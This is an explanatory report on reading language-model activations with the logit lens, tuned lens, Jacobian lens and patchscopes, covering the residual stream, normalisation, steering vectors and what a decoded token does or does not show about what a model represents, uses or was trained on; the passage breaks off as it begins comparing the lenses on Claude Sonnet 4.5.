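# Reading promoted concepts with the logit lens and patchscopes, and what such readings show about what a model has learned

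## What can be read out of a language model's activations?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes many long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't understand just by looking at them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, use two methods, the logit lens and patchscopes, to put into words what an activation is "about". The logit lens applies the model's output step to an activation from partway through the computation, which produces a ranked list of words. A patchscope inserts the activation into a separate prompt and lets a model continue the text. The output of either method is called the readout.

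Readouts are easy to produce and very easy to over-interpret. In an example from Northeastern's *Week 1*, a page from a university course on interpretability, the prompt is "Miles Davis plays the", and decoding successive layers of the model gives "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet". The model may be doing something like narrowing down an answer. The students must next work out which further experiments would turn an observation of this kind into a scientific claim. That is much harder than producing the readout, and it requires some knowledge of how a model gets from a prompt to a prediction.

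### From a prompt to a prediction

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to explain models to people outside the field. The expected continuation is "Rome".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. The computation at a token's position starts with that vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model of fairly ordinary size, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

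A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{FFN}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The running total is called the residual stream, and an activation here means its value at one layer and one token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, but the stream does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

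At the start, the stream at each position encodes little more than which token stands there, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* puts it. The last token of the example prompt is "of", and "of" has nothing to do with Rome. So attention must carry something over from the "Colosseum" positions before the model can give the right answer. Attention only ever looks backwards, which makes the last position the only one with access to the whole prompt. The next token is predicted from there, and researchers often read there too. (The model computes a prediction at every earlier position as well. Ordinary users never see those.)

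After the last layer, $L$, comes the output step, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes in one line:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN (layer normalisation) subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), models such as Llama 2 use a variant, RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both versions discard the vector's length, so doubling every number in $h_L$ leaves the output unchanged. If a readout of activations uses the same step, a tiny vector and a huge one that point the same way give the same result with the same apparent confidence.

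The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's logit, or raw score. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. Suppose the vocabulary held only "Rome", "Italy" and "Paris", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. The probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

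Anything that raises a token's logit promotes that token, either directly or by changing what later layers add. The final vector is a sum, and $W_U$ acts on each term separately, so Ferrando and colleagues can split the logits into one contribution from each attention head, one from each feed-forward network and one from the original token vector. Normalisation complicates the split, but for a fixed input one can treat it as little more than a rescaling. An update that points along the "Rome" row of $W_U$ promotes "Rome" directly, but an update that points elsewhere can still promote it through later layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that the direct path from a token's starting vector to $W_U$ tends to capture simple patterns of which word commonly follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". They also found that in large models the token vectors and the unembedding mostly involve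 a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another.

### Directions, finetuning and steering

A direction in activation space is a vector considered without its length. Each row of $W_U$ gives one, and interpretability researchers look for others that correspond to concepts. Single coordinates of the residual stream are less promising because the choice of axes is arbitrary. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would give a model that behaves identically.

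The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. If it holds, projecting an activation onto the direction should measure roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to an activation should push the model's behaviour towards the concept (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists a fair number of counterexamples and treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

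The rows of $W_U$ must also overlap, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions and vocabularies are larger than that. Any vector that promotes "cake" will therefore promote some other tokens too, whether or not they are related to what the vector does in the model.

Finetuning means training an already trained model, the base model, further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of texts. This changes the model's weights, so the same sentence produces slightly different activations before and after. The activation difference is the finetuned model's activation minus the base model's at the same layer and position.

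Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model generates text. An activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. $v$ can be any vector with the same dimension as $h$, including an activation difference. Finding a good $\alpha$ takes trial and error, because the text becomes incoherent if $\alpha$ is too large. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an automated search for the largest $\alpha$ that still left the output coherent.

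### One readout, four claims

Suppose a researcher has a finetuned model and its base model but no access to the finetuning data. She runs both models on news stories and weather reports, decodes the difference between their activations, and finds "cake" near the top of the list of decoded tokens. This case is realistic because the same paper includes models finetuned on false facts about baking cakes. What can she conclude?

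A researcher who reads "cake" out of an activation vector might say that the concept of cake can be decoded from the vector, that the model represents cake there, that the model uses this representation, or that its training data contained text about cake. People move from one of these claims to another without noticing, but each needs a fact that the readout does not provide. The rest of this report covers which of these claims hold up when tested.

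**Decodable.** With the logit lens, "cake" appears at the top of the list because the "cake" row of $W_U$ has a large product with the vector. For the concept to be decodable, the readout has to vary with something, such as whether the vector came from a cake-related source. The usual measure is mutual information, $I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. Suppose half of a set of vectors come from cake-related sources. If "cake" shows up for 90% of that half and 10% of the rest, the readout supplies about 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to tell which half a vector belongs to. If it shows up equally often for both halves, the readout supplies no information about the source, however high "cake" ranks.

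So she still needs to know, for comparison, whether "cake" also comes up when she decodes random vectors or the difference vector from a model finetuned on tax law. The Northeastern course raises a similar worry about English readouts from models processing other languages, which is that a matrix trained mostly on English might turn almost any vector into English words.

Even a good comparison can mislead about which concept is involved. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, that seems to detect grammatical categories but may instead detect individual words and get the categories right as a by-product. Similarly, the researcher's vector might track recipes in general, or sugar, with "cake" merely the nearest available word. The decoder can also work out too much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.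 Barez and colleagues describe a standard check for probes, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and measure how much better it does on the real ones. A patchscope's decoder is an entire language model, so the risk is hardly smaller there.

**Represented.** Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and anyone can decode it by counting them, but nothing in the tree represents its age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to distinguish information from representation, which requires that a system's own operations be sensitive to what its states are about. In an earlier debate on this issue in neuroscience, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argued in *Decoding the Brain* against inferring what neural activity represents from what one can decode from it. They called this inference the "decoder's dictum".

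Machine learning papers often use "representation" so loosely that calling something a representation is trivial. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, explicitly treat "representation" and "activation" as synonyms, which makes every activation a representation of something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets a stricter standard. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether all are necessary. The running example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about which ink the printer had in stock. Nobody's behaviour depends on the information about the ink,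 so the map represents only the streets. Similarly, the researcher's vector may carry information about "cake" that the model uses, or information that it doesn't use.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a similar list but adds that the state must be capable of misrepresenting. An example would be a text about soap carved to look like a sponge cake, on which the state wrongly registers cake and the model goes on to recommend a slice. Yetman thinks this requirement is unnecessary because errors in a representation do not by themselves explain failure. A map that is accurate only about highways still works well for a driver who stays on them. Still, an error like the one about soap would be impressive evidence, because a state that merely correlated with the text should not lead the model to treat soap as cake.

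Both accounts make use part of what representation is, so two of the four claims risk becoming the same claim. They still differ in scope. Harding ties representation to a particular task. Yetman objects that having a map of Toronto should explain getting from anywhere in the city to anywhere else, and this seems the better way to use the word "representation". Saying that the model represents cake is then a claim about a whole range of cake-related behaviour. For that claim to be true, changing the state must change that behaviour in ways that make sense for cake.

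The claim that a concept is **used** concerns a particular output. The researcher found "cake" while the model was processing weather reports, but the model may continue those reports exactly as the base model would. If so, the cake component doesn't affect those continuations, though it may affect other outputs.

The obvious test is to take the component out. Given a direction $w$ for cake, one replaces the activation $h$ with

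$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

and looks at what happens to the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this approach to Elazar and colleagues, who found the direction with a probe, removed it and measured the change in performance. If the model stops bringing up cake and its bread recipes are as good as before, the claim of use is in decent shape. A null result is weaker evidence than it looks, as Barez and colleagues warn, because the model may hold the same information in a second place. Removal can also damage neighbouring concepts.

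The other standard test, activation patching, copies an activation from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues take an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the Colosseum prompt, and the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". When they decode that activation, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. The patch replaces the whole vector, so it shows that the model uses the vector but not which of the decoded words, if any, names the part that changed the answer.

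A probe can decode information from activations that don't affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

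The last claim, that the model was trained on text about cake, is about the model's history, and no test on the vector alone can settle it. Taken literally, it is also nearly trivial, since any large sample of the web includes text about cake. The researcher wants to know whether the *finetuning* data did, which is why she subtracted the base model's activations.

Even after the subtraction, the readout can mislead her about the finetuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* includes a model finetuned on number sequences that were generated to give it a preference for cats. The readout of its activation difference includes "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent working from the readouts and from conversations with the model concluded that it had been finetuned for "cat- and pet-centered content", and the automated grader gave that answer five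 out of five. The answer is a fair description of what the training did to the model, but it would be wrong as a description of the training text, which did not mention cats.

To make the claim about cake, the researcher needs either the finetuning data or a good substitute. The best substitute is a control model, finetuned in the same way on data without text about cake. If "cake" also appears in the control's readout, it came from something other than finetuning text about cake.

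## What does the logit lens compute?

For the activation $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, the logit lens computes

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation. This is the model's ordinary prediction formula with $h_\ell$ in place of the last layer's activation.

To see what the swap does, write $u_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. The model's real prediction is then

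$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + \dots + u_L)\big)$$

Setting every $u$ to zero gives the logit lens, so the readout is exactly what the model would output if every later layer added nothing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) aptly calls the resulting scores "pseudo-logits". *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) gives much the same pair of equations and says the lens shows what the model "knows" at layer $\ell$, but the equations don't support that claim because they describe a truncated model that nobody trained. Training scores only the final output, so a middle activation has to be useful to the next layer, and whether $W_U$ also turns it into sensible words is an empirical question.

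The readout step contains no attention and no feed-forward network (Nguyen, 2026, *IG-Lens*), so no information moves between positions while it runs. If "Rome" appears at the final "of" in the Colosseum prompt, attention had already brought information there by that layer. The relevant information may still be at the "Colosseum" positions if "Rome" doesn't appear.

How much the skipped layers matter varies from token to token. Nguyen ran Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, on the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The tokeniser splits the city into "H" and "anoi", and the full model is almost certain of "anoi" once it has "H". One layer before the end, the logit lens gives "anoi" only about 41%. For the word "capital" it already gives about 96% at layer 12, then drops by 8 points at layer 14 and recovers. (Nguyen presents these figures as a new way to attribute a prediction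 to layers. With the default settings, each layer's score is one logit-lens probability minus the previous one.)

The formula also assumes a pre-norm architecture, which is now common. In pre-norm models, each attention or feed-forward step normalises a copy of the stream as its input and leaves the stream itself unchanged. Post-norm models normalise the stream after every addition, so even a later layer that added nothing would change the vector. Jumping to the output step skips these normalisations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) extends the method to address this problem in a chess-playing network.

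### Early readings of GPT-2

The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. Most of the post is about a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, activations of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The main test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

When nostalgebraist read the top token after each layer, it tended to be nonsense at first, then a word of the right part of speech or register, and by the middle of the network a decent guess at the next token. The remaining layers refined that guess. Some of these phases were sometimes missing.

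The intermediate readings were often wrong but plausible. After "GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before "oregressive". After "175", it gave "million" and later a comma, although the correct continuation was "billion". The readings approach the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

A second observation, which surprised nostalgebraist more, was that GPT-2's early layers almost never decoded to the input token. One might expect them to, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. After a single layer, the decoded distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input. Commenters pointed out that KL divergence, the measure of closeness, gives different answers depending on which distribution one starts from. The jump was much smaller when measured from the input. The input token also often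 kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,257 tokens.

The post's best example of something the lens misses is a text whose first sentence notes that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter. The second sentence begins "Other times, when people say", and the model correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word. At the position where it made the prediction, the word ranked low until the very last layers, although the model must have kept the information needed to copy a rare word. At the first "plasma", the token's own rank stayed very high, so a late attention layer may have copied it from there.

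The logit lens depends on a model's layers using similar coordinates. A model could do the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its activations at every layer, and the lens would produce garbage from it. Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why real models don't do this. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the coordinates similar across layers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees readable output, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens works poorly on several later models, such as BLOOM. Nostalgebraist's post also warned that the lens gives an incomplete view of the model.

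The logit lens is still widely used. *MicroLens* (2026), which describes a tool for viewing and editing the residual stream, notes that researchers have used lens readouts to argue that multilingual models pass through English when processing other languages, and that models compute the intermediate steps of multi-step questions internally.

### From activations to any vector

Apart from normalisation, $W_U$ acts on each term of the residual stream separately, so the logit lens can be applied to parts of an activation as well as the whole. The calculation is a dot product with each row of $W_U$, which works for any vector with the right number of entries, such as a single layer's update, a column of a weight matrix, a steering vector or an activation difference. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the single-layer version direct logit attribution.

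Decoding a whole activation gives a prediction, while decoding one part of it shows how much that part raises or lowers each token's logit along the direct path, with no other layer in between. Turning these logit changes into probabilities makes little sense, because their effect on a probability depends on everything else in the stream. For example, adding 1 to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%.

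The difference between two tokens' logits is easier to interpret than either logit alone. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, gave GPT-2 Small the text "A report about the Impressionists". The model gave "has" 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a gap of 3.1 logits, so it favoured the grammatical verb by about 22 to 1. Splitting the gap into contributions from each input token showed that the preference came from "report", which the verb has to agree with, and not from the nearer plural "Impressionists".

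A toy model with three tokens and three dimensions shows how the arithmetic works. Leave out normalisation, and let the rows of $W_U$ be

- cat: (2, 0, 0)
- dog: (1.5, 1, 0)
- bond: (0, 0, 2)

Suppose the activation is (1, 0.2, 1.2). The logit for "cat" is 2 × 1 = 2, for "dog" it is 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.7, and for "bond" it is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. "Bond" has the highest probability, 46%.

Adding the steering vector (1, 0, 0) raises the logit of "cat" by 2, to 4. It also raises "dog" by 1.5, to 3.2, because both rows have a positive first coordinate, even though the vector may have nothing to do with dogs. Promoting "cat" without changing "dog" would take something like (1, −1.5, 0), which doesn't point along the "cat" row. "Bond" stays at 2.4, but its probability falls from 46% to 12% because the other two logits are now higher.

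### Concepts in the feed-forward layers

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied this kind of reading to a model's weights. The output of a feed-forward network is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

The value vectors $v_i$ are part of the model's weights, so they are the same for every input. A small GPT-2 with 12 layers has about 36,000 of them, and one can decode each without running the model. The coefficients $m_i$ depend on the input and scale each vector's effect on the logits. Raising a token's logit by 0.7 roughly doubles its odds against a token that the vector doesn't affect.

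Geva and colleagues took ten random value vectors from each layer of two models, GPT-2 and WikiLM, which was trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens for each vector and marked any pattern that covered at least four tokens. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". Another promoted "which", "whose", "whom" and similar words.

In GPT-2, 37% of the value vectors' top tokens belonged to some pattern, against 16% for random vectors with a similar spread of values. In WikiLM the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The random baseline shows how readily people find patterns in lists of words. The standard for a pattern was also fairly generous, and one published annotation groups "front", "upstream", "north", "Then" and "Pre" under "positions/directions". But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it is proportionally larger for patterns of meaning,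 which covered 24.9% of tokens for GPT-2's value vectors and 4% for random ones. All the patterns in WikiLM's random vectors were names.

A feed-forward layer's output is a sum of many value vectors, and it may not be readable even when those vectors are. When Geva and colleagues decoded the complete output of a feed-forward layer in GPT-2, excluding lists of punctuation and very common words, only 11.8% of top tokens fit a pattern, compared with 36.7% for single value vectors. Activation differences are also sums, so decoding one won't necessarily produce a clean list of cake words.

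The authors tested whether "promoting", the word in the paper's title, was accurate. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they compared tokens that rose to the top of the decoded list and stayed there with tokens that fell from the top. They looked at the ten value vectors with the largest contributions in the layer where the token rose or fell. The mean push was 1.3 logits for tokens that rose and 0.1 for tokens that fell. The strongest single push on tokens that rose averaged 8.5 logits. So the tokens that fell were mostly overtaken rather than pushed down, like "bond" in the toy model.

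The last few layers are an exception because a small group of value vectors there gives extreme scores to rare tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that these vectors carry the existing prediction forward without changing its top tokens. The rare words read from such a vector would be a poor guide to what it does. In other layers, the readings were good enough to help steer GPT-2's output. Strengthening ten value vectors chosen because they promote words such as "safe" and "thank" cut its toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8% on prompts designed to provoke them.

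### Normalisation and difference vectors

So far the arithmetic has left out normalisation, which divides by a number that depends on the whole activation. For a whole activation this causes no trouble, since the lens simply applies the same step as the model. A difference vector never goes through that step alone, and researchers have to choose how to treat it. Here are four ways to read (1, 0, 0) in the toy model, using RMSNorm without its learned scale:

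| Method | cat | dog | bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | +2.00 | +1.50 | 0 |
| Normalise the vector itself | +3.46 | +2.60 | 0 |
| Divide the vector by the steered activation's scale | +1.48 | +1.11 | 0 |
| Normalise the activation with and without the vector, then subtract | +0.76 | +0.50 | −0.86 |

Only the last row gives the real change in the logits. "Bond" falls there even though the vector has no component along its unembedding row. Adding the vector makes the activation longer, and normalisation then scales the whole activation back to a fixed length, which shrinks the part that promotes "bond". This result holds only for this activation, and another prompt would give different numbers.

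Normalising the vector itself is convenient because it treats a difference exactly like an activation. But it also removes the vector's length, so (0.01, 0, 0) would also score +3.46 for "cat". If the normalisation includes a learned offset, this method adds the offset to every vector it reads, which boosts the same tokens each time. Subtracting two complete readings cancels the offset.

Direct logit attribution usually takes the shortcut of "freezing" the normalisation, which means dividing by the activation's scale. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this shortcut on every attention head in GPT-2 Small. They compared its estimates with the exact change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output just before the final normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average effect. They found no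 consistent ratio between the estimated and exact effects, so multiplying the estimates by a constant wouldn't correct them. When they finetuned the model to work without normalisation, the error fell to zero.

When normalisation isn't handled properly, the words in a readout are usually still fairly reliable, but their scores are not. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its logit-lens results for GPT-2's components with a method that handles normalisation properly, and the results differed only in magnitude. Geva and colleagues decoded GPT-2's value vectors with and without normalisation, and the top-30 lists overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with roughly zero for random vectors.

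Some parts of a model, such as the "confidence neurons" in the last layer, work mainly through the normalisation. These neurons affect all logits about equally, which by itself would leave the probabilities unchanged. But they also write large vectors into the stream, so the normalisation shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activity of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average, the model's predictions got worse. The same replacement had no effect in the version without normalisation. A researcher could not learn what these neurons do from a ranked list of tokens.

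### What a high rank means

When "cat" ranks first in the readout of an activation, it would be the model's most likely next token if no later layer added anything. When "cat" ranks first for a steering vector, adding that vector just before the output step would raise the logit of "cat" more than any other logit. Both statements are exact for the toy model, and normalisation seldom changes the ranking much.

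We can't tell from the rank whether the output would change. The vector (0.1, 0, 0) also has "cat" at the top of its list, but adding it to the toy activation gives logits of 2.2, 1.85 and 2.4, so "bond" still has the highest logit. For a value vector, we can't even tell the direction of the effect, because GPT-2's coefficients can be negative. With a negative coefficient, a value vector that has "coffee" and "tea" at the top of its list lowers the logits of those words. Geva and colleagues found negative coefficients among the ten largest contributions in some cases.

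The rank also doesn't show what the model was responding to. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained a model whose feed-forward units have to switch clearly on or off. In that model, 78% of the feed-forward detectors responded cleanly to some feature of the text, but only about half decoded to a recognisable category of words. Those that didn't decode this way tended to carry abstract concepts.

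The direct path skips the later layers. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, describe how those layers can change an update's effect. A later attention head may amplify or cancel the update. A later feed-forward network may turn an update unrelated to the answer into one that promotes the answer, and no linear readout can detect this in advance.

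Experiments with long texts show that direct promotion is a useful measure but can mislead. In each text, one sentence implied the answer to a question without stating it. For example, an attention head might read "Eiffel Tower" and write an update that promotes "Yuki", the name that answers the question. Each head's score was how much it promoted the right answer when reading the relevant sentence, minus how much it did so when reading the rest of the text. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero, while disabling random heads had very little effect.

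The lowest-scoring heads also promoted the right answer strongly, but mostly while attending to irrelevant parts of the text. A list of promoted tokens would have made them look just as important as the high-scoring heads. When Gema and colleagues disabled 50 of these low-scoring heads, the models answered about as well as before.

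## Why does the logit lens fail in earlier layers, and what do its replacements measure?

A model's last layer has to leave its results in the directions that $W_U$ reads, or the model will predict badly. An earlier layer, such as layer 10, can store "cake" along any direction, as long as later layers turn it towards the "cake" row of $W_U$ before the output. Representational drift is this tendency for a concept's direction to change from layer to layer.

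In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues measured drift in Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They computed how the coordinates of the activations vary together at each layer and compared these patterns across layers. The further apart two layers were, the less their patterns matched. The pattern often changed sharply at the last layer, which is a problem for the logit lens because it treats every layer as if it were the last. A few coordinates also varied enormously at some layers but not at others, including two that began to do so at layer 4. Coordinates that large can dominate the dot products with $W_U$, whatever the rest of the vector contains.

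How badly the logit lens fails varies a lot between models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in a version that kept the model's last layer in place. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Decoding "cake" at the word "cake" in BLOOM may therefore show only that the text contained the word.

Readouts that look sensible can still be biased. Even if an early layer leaves the next token uncertain, the lens's average probability for each token over a large body of text should match the model's own average. Belrose and colleagues measured the mismatch with the KL divergence and found around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, by only 0.0068 bits. The lens's bias is large enough that some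 tokens rank high whatever the text is about.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens sets every later update $u$ to zero, which is a poor stand-in if the updates have a large average. A later layer might add much the same vector to every activation, and $W_U$ would then work properly only with that vector included. The first repair is to replace the missing updates with a learned constant, $b_\ell$:

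$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

A constant can't undo a change of direction, so Belrose and colleagues also multiply the activation by a learned matrix $A_\ell$. The result is the tuned lens:

$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

To find $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, they freeze the model, run it on ordinary text and minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final output $p$ and the lens's output:

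$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}\right]$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Training starts from $A_\ell = I$, the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens and learns its corrections in about 250 steps. It is trained to match the model's own prediction, so training rewards it for reproducing the model's wrong answers and doesn't reward it for picking up facts that the model fails to use.

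Reusing $W_U$ keeps the lens small. For activations of 4,096 numbers, $A_\ell$ has about 17 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix for a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens would have about a billion. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every family of models that Belrose and colleagues tried. They also found that a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model finetuned from it, so finetuning apparently hadn't changed the relevant directions much.

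The training objective is also the tuned lens's main weakness. Suppose a middle layer encodes only that a question asks for a planet's colour. "Red" may be the most likely final answer given that information, so training favours a lens that outputs "red" before the model has identified the planet. When a tuned lens gives the correct answer early, the model may already have computed it, or the answer may just be easy to predict from the information in that layer.

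### The J-lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a matrix based on how changes in an activation affect the model's output, rather than one trained to make predictions.

The calculation starts with a small change $\delta$ to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at position $t$ and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. For a small enough $\delta$, the alteration is close to

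$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is a matrix called the Jacobian. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final activation changes as coordinate $j$ of the earlier one changes. At the same position, the final activation is $h_\ell$ plus the later updates, so the Jacobian splits in two:

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\frac{\partial u_{k,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

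The $I$ term is the direct path, along which $\delta$ stays in the residual stream until the end. The sum is the later layers' response to $\delta$. Later positions have no direct path, so $\delta$ affects them only through attention.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes up what a direction generally leads the model to say with what this prompt does with it. If a prompt asks for the opposite of "hot", strengthening "hot" in the middle of the model may well make "cold" more likely at the end. To get the general effect, the J-lens averages over source positions, over the positions from there onwards, and over a set of prompts:

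$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand prompts of 128 tokens, though ten were already enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses in their tests. (For their main model they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, which gave slightly cleaner readouts.) The average is one matrix per layer, and the readout applies it before the usual output step:

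$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Setting $J_\ell = I$ gives the logit lens, so using it amounts to assuming that later layers don't respond to changes in the activation, or that their responses cancel out on average.

The J-lens also gives every token its own direction at every layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) works these directions out for models that use RMSNorm. The direction for a token $w$ is

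$$d_w = (\Gamma J_\ell)^\top u_w$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row of $W_U$ written as a column and $\Gamma$ is the learned scale in the normalisation, written as a diagonal matrix. The token's score is the dot product of $d_w$ with the activation, divided by the root mean square of $J_\ell h_\ell$. The divisor is the same for all tokens, so only the dot products affect the ranking. These directions can steer the model as well as label its activations.

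In the toy model with "cat" (2, 0, 0), "dog" (1.5, 1, 0) and "bond" (0, 0, 2), the logit lens gave the activation (1, 0.2, 1.2) a score of 2.4 for "bond" and 2 for "cat". Suppose now that this activation comes from an earlier layer, and that the later layers swap the first and third coordinates:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.2\\1.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.2\\0.2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

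The scores become 2.4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 2 for "bond". "Cat" now comes first because its direction at this layer is (0, 0, 2), which $W_U$ decodes as "bond". The steering vector (1, 0, 0) promotes "cat" and "dog" when added just before the output step, but only "bond" when added at this earlier layer.

The swap in the example is exactly linear, but a real model's later layers are not. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, while the J-lens multiplies the whole activation by $J_\ell$ and omits whatever the later layers add regardless of that activation. For a whole activation, the output is therefore better read as a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, than as a prediction of the next word. The approximation suits steering vectors and activation differences better because they are changes to an activation, though not always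 small ones.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review invited by Anthropic, illustrates why later positions matter. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and other facts at the "Jordan" position, before any question appears. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, a J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. The review attributes the rest of the full J-lens's advantage to later positions.

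### Final answers and intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They numbered its layers from 0 to 100 by depth, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.

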